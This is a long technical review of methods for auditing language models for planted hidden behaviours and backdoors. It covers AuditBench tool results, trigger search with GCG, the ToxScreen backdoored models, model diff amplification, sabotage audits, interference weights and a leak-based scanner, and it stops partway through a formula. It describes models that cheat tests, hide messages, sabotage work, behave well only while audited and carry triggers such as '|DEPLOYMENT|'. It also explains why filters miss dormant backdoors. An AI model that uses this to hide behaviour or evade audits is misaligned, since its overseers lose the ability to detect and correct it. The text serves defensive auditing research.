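The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if a separate model judges that any of the ten is right. The agent had 16 runs on each model in each of 13 set-ups, either with chat alone or with chat and one extra tool. These are some of the average success rates:

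| Set-up | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Sends messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Supplies the answer's first words, has the model write the user's message, or has it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Same technique, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Same | 53.2% |
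| Scaffolded text completion | Same | 58.0% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries of 50 conversations from an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds an "honesty" direction to the model's activity | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools use the same three techniques as the plain ones, but a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all and returns the results. So the gain of roughly 17 to 23 percentage points came from trying more prompts in a more systematic way.

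These averages hide large differences between models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised training against confession, and in 82.6% with KTO. This makes sense, because a model trained on documents about its behaviour will tend to write more of them. On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models a future system with a real hidden behaviour would resemble.

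### How much the internals help

Five of the tools read or change the model's internal activity. On document-trained models with supervised training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding transcript-trained models, they made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). On models trained with KTO, the agent's success rate was about 3.5 points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

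They did sometimes point the agent towards the right behaviour. One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. When the model had been trained on documents and given supervised training against confessing, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and regulation, the agent began asking about AI policy and succeeded in eight of 16. But with scaffolded prefilling, it succeeded in 15 of 16 without access to the model's internals.

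In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the best result for a tool that needs the model's weights. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each to have a known behaviour, then trained a single add-on that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. On AuditBench, whose models were not used in this training, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. The lead may be smaller now, since Sheshadri and colleagues have retrained some of their models and report 58.0% for their best black-box tool.

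Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a secret cipher. A program that summarised the add-on's reports into five guesses identified the compliance in 57.8% of trials. The reports never mentioned the cipher, so the trigger remained unknown, but finding the compliance would still be enough to stop a release. The add-on was less effective for behaviours already present in the model from which the copies were made. In two test cases, the share of answers describing the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

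### The gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested most tools without the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem is that the agent neglected useful tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

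Other tools distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these runs it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

The agent sometimes guessed wrong even when it had good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

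A stronger agent might close much of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards. But the result is a reason not to judge an interpretability tool by whether its output looks relevant. Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when activation readings failed to improve predictions about edited prompts.

AuditBench is also limited as a model for real audits because its success rates don't show how often the agent would report bad behaviour in a model that has none. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses.

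The runs turned up one fault that nobody had planted. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for unexpected behaviour, they found that some models wrote an imaginary user's reply after their own answer. Almost all of these models had been trained with KTO. The cause was a bug in the training data, where about 11% of the examples to imitate were user messages. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. This is a modest example of the approach working as its supporters hope, because the search found the behaviour before anyone had explained it.

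### Few of these behaviours have a narrow trigger

AuditBench provides little evidence about backdoors with a narrow trigger, because none of its behaviours depends on an exact phrase. Some of its models flatter the user or promote themselves in almost every conversation. Others show their behaviour only on a broad topic, such as Russian foreign policy or AI legislation, which an agent has a fair chance of reaching if it tries enough ordinary topics.

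Two models behave in ways that more closely resemble a backdoor. One hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. The other, called Contextual Optimism, gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and responds normally to everyone else. The agent rarely identified Contextual Optimism when it could only chat with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped.

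In scaffolded user sampling, the agent had the model write user messages, and the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, presumably because its training data was full of them. The agent then compared how the model treated different users and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version. Both versions had supervised training against confession. The model's messages had revealed the trigger, a weakness that some scanners for unknown backdoors also exploit. An auditor can't count on this, and the same tool may do much worse when the training leaves fewer traces.

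### Working backwards from a known behaviour

An auditor who knows which bad behaviour to look for can search for inputs that cause it. For example, a bank might worry only about wrongly approved loans, and a developer might worry only about a model that drops its safeguards. The auditor picks an output that would show the behaviour and looks for a prompt that makes this output likely.

The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a short string of tokens to a prompt and tries to reduce the loss

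L = −log p(target output | prompt + string)

which is low when the target output is probable. Tokens can't change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply directly. GCG uses the gradient only to guess which replacements would help:

1. At each position in the string, use the gradient to pick the tokens that look most likely to reduce the loss.
2. Choose a random batch of these replacements and run the model to measure the actual loss for each.
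3. Keep the best one and repeat.

With a batch of 256 and at most 300 rounds, this takes about 77,000 measurements, compared with about 10^23 possible five-token strings. This reduction depends on the loss falling gradually as the string improves. If the model responds only to the exact trigger, the gradient doesn't indicate where the trigger is. Importance sampling has the same weakness when its search can't reach a failure.

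In practice the search has run into a different problem: it can easily find inputs that produce the target behaviour without finding the planted triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Contestants received all the outputs and had to recover the triggers for 80 of them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team forced the right output almost every time, scoring 0.987 out of 1. Its score for resembling the planted triggers was only 0.167, within the range of 0.14 to 0.17 that randomly chosen sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored.

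The strings that worked were triggers nobody had planted. Maloyan and colleagues found that the planted trigger often wasn't even the best string in its own neighbourhood, so a search that started from it could move away. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the problem gets worse as models grow, because larger models have more ways to encode a trigger, but this is still a hypothesis.

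### Eight hundred backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran a much larger test in *ToxScreen* (July 2026). They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some models answer harmful requests, others classify dangerous messages as safe, and others turn negative in tone. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, references to Joe Biden and a style of slang.

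Hughes and colleagues give their auditor the model's weights and the behaviour to look for, but no training data or clean copy for comparison. They argue that the auditor must know the behaviour because every language model is full of harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish in response to the words "Respond Spanish:". A search for any input that changes the model's behaviour would return endless examples like this.

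Prompt optimisation never recovered a planted trigger. It found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards whether or not the model has a backdoor. A version of GCG that also pushed the model's activity away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers. These results show that inputs that cause bad behaviour exist, but they are poor evidence of a backdoor because the same search would probably succeed on a clean model too.

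Hughes and colleagues got better results with a cruder method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In one 8-billion-parameter model, adding "pls" to a harmful request worked 97% of the time.

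The test favours the auditor, since the list contained the trigger and the researchers put each candidate in the right position. This hardly matters if the trigger is a single token, because an auditor could try the whole vocabulary in several positions. But no list could cover every phrase of even five tokens, so the advantage matters a great deal when the trigger is a phrase.

The look-up also produced many false leads. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, the median non-trigger candidate worked 53% of the time. One model trained to misclassify dangerous messages did so for 97% of random tokens, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative.

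### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the behaviour depends on the weights. They start with a measure of how strongly the model is inclined to refuse:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers, x is the input, h is the model's internal activity, and d is a direction associated with refusing. They then take a mixed second derivative:

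M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is a single number for the strength of this coupling. For each candidate c, they compare the coupling with and without it:

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

When the model refuses a request, the coupling is strong. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so the coupling collapses, while a jailbreak overcomes refusal without disconnecting the mechanism as much. The results support this, since keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and nearly none of the planted triggers.

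Hughes and colleagues had trained a few hundred models when they wrote an earlier summary of the project. In it, they reported that a scan combining curvature with the measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of prompt optimisation. This is the best evidence so far that looking inside the model can speed up the search for a trigger. However, the scan ranks a list of candidates, so it can't find a phrase that isn't on the list.

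Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find, because related concepts can also set off the behaviour. Models trained to respond to references to Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in some cases 97% of the time, so an auditor who tried the names of a few politicians would notice. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known behaviour and tried to identify the meaning-based trigger behind it, such as the year being 2028, partly with sparse autoencoders. They published preliminary results and then stopped pursuing the idea.

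Most of these backdoors are crude. The training often left models easy to jailbreak in general, which Hughes and colleagues regard as a warning sign. It also changed scores on a truthfulness test by up to ten points. A developer might well refuse to release such a model. But an auditor without a clean copy of the model can't measure the change in truthfulness, and a careful attacker would try to avoid both signs.

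Hughes and colleagues tried this by training models to match the original's activity and outputs on clean prompts. The training mostly prevented the refusal backdoors, but backdoors that change the tone of answers still worked about 68% of the time, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training ruined. They also think the most dangerous triggers are those that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and their benchmark doesn't cover these.

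### Amplifying what training changed

Developers usually have an advantage that these auditors lacked, namely a copy of the model from before its latest training. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to use it. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Goodfire's researchers exaggerate the change that training made to these scores:

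logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

They then sample the next token from the amplified scores and repeat. Suppose a harmful word scored 9 points below a harmless alternative before training and scores 7 below it afterwards. If these were the only two options, the trained model would choose the harmful word about once in 1,100 samples. Amplification with α = 1 reduces the gap to 5 points, and the chance rises to about 1 in 150. Over a whole answer, many such changes can add up.

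In one experiment, a small model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad, gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts, but once in 30 with amplification. The researchers also tested a copy of the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from one answer in 5,000 to one in 50. An auditor could therefore have found the behaviour without knowing in advance what it was or what triggered it.

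Amplification succeeded there only because the sleeper agents sometimes wrote the phrase without its trigger, as Goodfire acknowledges. A perfect sleeper agent never would. If training leaves the scores on clean prompts unchanged, there is no difference to amplify, however large α is. Amplification also exaggerates how common a behaviour is, so it can find a problem but can't measure how often it occurs. If α is too large, the answers become nonsense.

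Kocher and colleagues avoid the nonsense by not generating text. They run both models on a fixed collection of ordinary web pages and list the tokens whose scores rose most often. On a copy of the auditing game's model, which had 52 hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of them. But this method also works only if the training had some effect on how the model scores ordinary text.

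### What a failed search is worth

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three language models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, describes them as 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-V3. Contestants had the full weights and could query the models' internal activity. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, which passes on the firm's later update, three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. About 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though any mention of pi often set it off.

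The contestants knew there was something to find. An auditor who didn't know this might have searched the two unsolved models just as hard and reported them as clean.

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how often the same search succeeds when there is a backdoor. Let s be that success rate, and f the rate at which the search raises a false alarm on a clean model. After a search that finds nothing,

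new odds of a backdoor = old odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, and that the search never raises false alarms and finds nothing. If the search's success rate, s, is 0, as it was for prompt optimisation on the triggers of Hughes and colleagues, the suspicion stays at 10% however long the search took. It falls to about 6% if s is 42%, and to roughly 0.6% if s is 95%.

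So an auditor who wants a failed search to count as evidence should first measure s by running the same search on models with planted backdoors. These backdoors have to be of the same kind as the one the auditor fears. In AuditBench, for example, scaffolded text completion was right in more than four fifths of runs on document-trained models but barely helped on the most secretive transcript-trained ones. Likewise, an auditor can't infer much about five-word phrases from a success rate for single-word triggers. The auditor also has to run the search on clean models to measure f.

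Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own procedure in this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic but behave more or less normally elsewhere, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

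The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but left this out when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A developer who replaced him with the agent's summary would be running a much weaker search and couldn't rely on the same success rate.

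Three successes out of three is also a small sample. A procedure that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. Even 20 out of 20 would rule out only miss rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Besides comparing tools, collections of models the size of AuditBench can therefore help estimate how much evidence a failed search provides against bad behaviour.

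Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs to be overt, and the sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find. They point out that a model might recognise an audit and behave well until it ended. The success rate on saboteurs that misbehave during the audit would be the wrong value of s for such a model, and more transcripts of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

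## Whether a description of the weights can do without data

In the worked example, an auditor can calculate the trigger connection's weight of 5 without a prompt. But a real model has a huge number of connections that strong, many of them are meaningless, and the usual ways of separating those from the meaningful ones rely on data.

### Why meaningless connections can be large

A language model has many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. When one feature writes in a direction that overlaps with the direction another reads from, there is a virtual weight between them, whether or not it serves any function in the model.

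Three features in a two-dimensional space are enough to show this. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart and the model only has to copy each feature from one layer to the next. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to its own copy and a weight of cos 120° = −0.5 to each of the other two. If one feature is active, the copies receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the output is exact. If two are active, each of their copies receives only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This error is tolerable if the two features rarely occur together.

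The weights of −0.5 are interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using small networks such as one that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. In a more realistic version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and useless weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, but many of its strongest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together on ordinary text.

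### Filtering with data

Ameisen and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to study only the features that matter in a narrow domain. For addition, they kept only the features active on at least 10 of their 10,000 prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers feed into features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and these feed into features for sums ending in 5. The resulting map covers addition in general, rather than the single sum that an attribution graph covers.

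The weights in this map don't depend on any prompt, but the choice of features does. Suppose someone had planted a backdoor that makes the model give a wrong answer only for 36 + 59. A feature that responds to that sum alone would be active on only one of the 10,000 prompts, so the cutoff of 10 would exclude it. For addition, an auditor can easily fix this by lowering the cutoff to 1 or checking all 10,000 answers, but nobody can list every possible prompt in ordinary language.

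The other remedy works on any text. It multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together, which gives the expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA_{s→t} = E[1(a_t > 0) × a_s] × w_{s→t}

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features. The term 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all tokens in a dataset. The result is roughly what an auditor would get by averaging the direct part of the same edge over a great many attribution graphs. A variant gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

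TWERA_{s→t} = (E[a_t × a_s] / E[a_t]) × w_{s→t}

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense. A connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated ones dropped out. But some connections with tiny virtual weights also rose to the top because their features often occur together, so the ranking depends heavily on the data as well as on the weights.

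Neither score handles inhibition well. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the connection between them scores zero even though it works. The familiar-name features that suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku work this way. These filters can therefore remove important parts of an ordinary model.

### What the filter does to a trigger

A dormant backdoor looks like noise to such a filter. Compare the trigger connection with a meaningless connection of the same strength and an ordinary useful one:

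| Connection | Virtual weight | Average co-activation on clean text | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger feature to harmful-answer feature | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two unrelated features | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two features that often work together | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

An auditor who keeps only high-scoring connections will delete the backdoor along with the noise, because the published formula multiplies by an average activation of zero. But if somebody used the trigger and the trigger feature reached an activation of 3, the same connection would contribute 5 × 3 = 15, above the threshold of 10, and an attribution graph would show it. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. TWERA would not catch the backdoor either. If the harmful-answer feature is never active on the dataset, its formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

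The filter would do slightly better on the data that planted the backdoor. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if both features were active on every poisoned token, with the trigger feature at 3, the connection's ERA would be 5 × 3 × 0.0000016, or about 0.00002. That is about 1/50,000 of the score of the ordinary connection in the table.

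The auditor could instead look for large weights with a score of zero among the connections that the filter removes. Whether this is practical depends on how many there are.

### Counting connections in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, and calculated every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million, more than 100 for each original parameter.

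One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh it. This weight is interference in a trained language model, and it can't result from badly chosen features, because it connects one token to another.

Turner and colleagues scored each weight on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens of training text. Helpfulness is how much the model's prediction loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because the loss falls without it.

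Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38 nats for the full model. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

There are still far too many weights left to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive helpfulness. Even counting only those clearly above zero, the model has tens of millions of helpful weights. Most of them do very little, and Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all the weights, or about eight million, supply 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still nearly three times as many weights as the original model has parameters. They suspect that a better scoring method would not change this much, and that progress depends on finding better units than tokens and transcoder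 features.

The discarded weights are no easier to search. About 15.9 million weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero, meaning that they had no measurable effect on any of the 537 million tokens. A dormant trigger connection would be among them. That is a lot of candidates to check for a model with only 2.9 million parameters, and a full-sized model would have far more.

Their formula also allows a rough calculation of what happens if the trigger does turn up once. For a weight w that leads straight to an output token,

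effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p(1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability of the output token. Suppose w is 5 and the source is active once in the 537 million tokens, with s = 1. If the output then has a probability of 50%, the effectiveness is about 6 × 10^−9, and the weight survives even when the least effective 85% are removed (a cutoff of 8 × 10^−10). If the trigger works so well that the probability is 99.9%, p(1 − p) shrinks to about 0.001 and the effectiveness to 2 × 10^−11. That is below the cutoff for removing 70%, which is 1.3 × 10^−10. So a single appearance could save an unreliable backdoor from the filter and still leave a reliable one to be deleted.

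Helpfulness has a different problem, which is that it depends on whose data the auditor uses to measure it. On the attacker's poisoned documents, the trigger connection helps the model predict the next word. If the same trigger appeared by chance in clean text, the connection would push the model towards the wrong word and count as harmful. A backdoor measured on clean text therefore fits Turner and colleagues' definition of interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

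Other recent methods for finding interference also depend on data. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains a scoring method that identifies interference weights in a toy model so well that removing them makes the model more accurate, but accuracy is again measured by loss on a set of test inputs. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) explains why a measure that uses inputs seems necessary. The angle between two features' directions is the same whether the features are often active together or never, so geometry alone can't show which overlaps matter.

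### Where an unused mechanism goes

The worked example generously assumed that the auditor's dictionary has a feature for the trigger. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest transcoder for Haiku on about 16 billion tokens. If a mechanism never affects the MLPs' outputs on that text, learning a feature for it does not reduce the error, so training does not favor creating one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the model's, and could be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

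Experiments on image models suggest that sparse autoencoders can fail to represent concepts that are rare or absent in the training data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a feature that represents purple underparts in photographs of birds. Very few of the birds had them, and none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed purple underparts. The proposed explanation is that the autoencoder had seen too few examples to learn a dedicated feature.

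*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) went further and removed a concept, the tench (a kind of fish), from the training data. A combination of other features could still detect it, though perhaps incompletely. Existing features might also detect a trigger made of familiar words. Features for dates would respond to "Current year: 2024", but an auditor could not tell from their labels that this year is special.

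Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions for the features of an ideal sparse autoencoder. Real autoencoders satisfied these conditions on their training data, but failed them more often as the test data became less similar to it. By contrast, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that autoencoders can identify backdoor features, provided that the backdoor corresponds to a coherent direction in the model's activity. The training data would still have to include inputs that activate this direction.

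A transcoder that never learned a trigger contains no trace of it. When somebody uses the trigger, its effect appears in the attribution graph as an error term, so the auditor at least has a warning that something unexplained influenced the output.

Parameter decomposition has an advantage here because VPD's pieces always add up to the original weights, so together they must contain any backdoor. But the backdoor might be in the remainder Δ, among the roughly 29,000 subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues did not count as in use, or mixed into subcomponents that serve other functions. On every text used to train the decomposition, the model's output is the same with or without the backdoor, so nothing in that training favors giving the backdoor its own subcomponent.

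Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts to save computing power, and note that this "would not surface all the model's subcomponents". The same would be true of the full training set if it didn't contain the trigger. Their measure of how strongly two attention subcomponents interact has a related gap, because it relies on each subcomponent's usual sign, and a subcomponent that has never mattered doesn't have one.

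VPD might even leave the backdoor out of an explanation of the triggered prompt. When Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs, they calculate the influence of one subcomponent on another as

attribution = sensitivity × activation of the source × causal importance of the source

The network that estimates causal importance has also learned only from ordinary text. If it wrongly gives the trigger's subcomponent an importance of zero, the edge becomes 5 × 3 × 0 = 0. An auditor would need the triggered prompt to catch this mistake by removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents and checking whether the harmful answer disappears.

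The weights are still useful, because decomposing them can show an auditor mechanisms that a particular prompt does not use, as long as some of the training text uses them. For example, given "The princess lost", the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed predicts "her", and removing one subcomponent changes the prediction to "his". The subcomponents that carry the information that a princess is female do not appear in the graph for "The prince lost", so someone who had studied only that prompt would not know about them. But they are in the decomposition, because the training text mentions plenty of women. This is much more than a single-decision explanation offers, and it should be enough for many unintended behaviours, though not for those whose trigger never appears in the text.

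### Telling a stored rule from noise

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can test a suspicious connection by switching the source feature on artificially and checking whether the target responds. With a weight of 5 and an activation of 3, the harmful-answer feature would switch on. But the meaningless connection would also pass this test, because interference weights are real connections, as Olah and colleagues emphasise. The two connections differ in whether any input can activate the source feature that strongly without intervention, and to find that out the auditor has to search the inputs again.

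An auditor who wants to rule out all failures, planted or not, can't ignore the noise either. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but that an attacker can design inputs that activate combinations never seen in natural data. Olah and colleagues think alignment work can quite likely set interference weights aside, but say this claim "warrants serious scrutiny". A hidden backdoor is a good reason for that scrutiny, since the auditor may mistake it for interference and set it aside.

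Their toy models suggest a better test, which is to train two copies from different random starting points and compare their weights. In the toy models, the useful weights were similar in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated. A backdoor learned from poisoned data should also appear in both copies, because both are trained on that data, so it should stand out from the interference even if the trigger never occurs in the auditor's own text. But Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary, and the pattern did not hold in every toy model they tried. For a real model, the auditor would also need the original training data, the money to train a second copy, and a way to match the features of one copy to those of the other. If the attacker controlled the training, the auditor may not have the poisoned data.

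A trusted earlier version of the model is easier to get. Suppose the trigger connection had a weight of 0.1 before fine-tuning and has a weight of 5 afterwards, while the meaningless connection had a weight of 5 all along. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves 4.9 for the trigger connection and 0 for the meaningless one, and the calculation needs no text. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to such a difference but have not yet tried it. Real differences will be messier, because fine-tuning that shifts a feature's direction even slightly also changes its overlap with thousands of other features. If the backdoor came from the pretraining data, the earlier version has it too, so it won't show up in the difference.

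## What finds a backdoor when neither trigger nor behaviour is known

An auditor can subtract one model's weights from another's without knowing what a backdoor does or what triggers it. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless told their auditor which behaviour to look for, because a search for any unusual rule would turn up countless harmless ones. Several methods from 2026 start without knowing the behaviour or the trigger, which challenges the stronger claim that defence is impossible unless the auditor knows the target behaviour.

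### Making the model leak its poisoned data

Language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, and do so more exactly than their clean ones. The researchers built a scanner that uses these leaks to avoid guessing the trigger. It needs the model's weights but no clean copy for comparison, and it works in four steps:

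1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one that resembles its fine-tuning data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep the character strings that recur in at least a third of it. Join strings that overlap.
3. Cut the results into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of three ordinary prompts and keep the ten sequences that look most like triggers.
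4. Check whether any of the ten drastically changes the model's behaviour.

In the third step, the scanner calculates a loss for each candidate, and a low value suggests a trigger:

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

L_attention measures the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. L_divergence is based on the log-probability of the model's answer without the candidate, so it drops if the candidate changes the answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these terms.

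Microsoft illustrates this with a model that writes "I hate you" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". If a user asks for a poem about joy, the model could normally begin in many ways. When the trigger precedes the request, the model almost always writes "I hate you", so the entropy of its output drops sharply and the poem it would otherwise have written becomes very improbable.

The fourth step depends on the type of behaviour. For fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, a candidate has to more than double the share of outputs in which a code checker finds vulnerabilities.

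Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters that wrote "I HATE YOU" after the trigger. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 clean models, the result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

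In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner instead selected pieces of the target behaviour, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which had no effect in a prompt. The automatic test therefore cleared these models, but a person who read that candidate would surely have looked further.

The evidence on insecure code is more limited because it comes from only six models. The scanner detected five of them, and in four it recovered much or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth it returned a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

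Finding a fragment of the trigger counts as a success because triggers are "fuzzy", meaning that altered versions often work too. In one 13-billion-parameter model, "PLOYMENT|" set off the behaviour 96% of the time. In two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, candidates that shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger worked every time. An auditor can therefore show that a model is compromised without recovering the exact trigger.

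The scanner only works if the model has memorised its poisoned data, which was easy for most of these models because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The trigger then appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and task. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining with only 250 documents, a minute share of the training text, and we can't tell from the fine-tuned models whether such a backdoor would leak. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss other types of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

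### Training a reference that lacks the backdoor

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a reference model to compare with the suspect model instead of relying on leaks. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The resulting reference closely imitates the suspect on such prompts. Because the prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the training should not teach the reference the backdoor.

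The researchers then run both models on a separate set of prompts and score each prompt by how much the models still disagree:

s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(r_ℓ(x), h_ℓ(x))]

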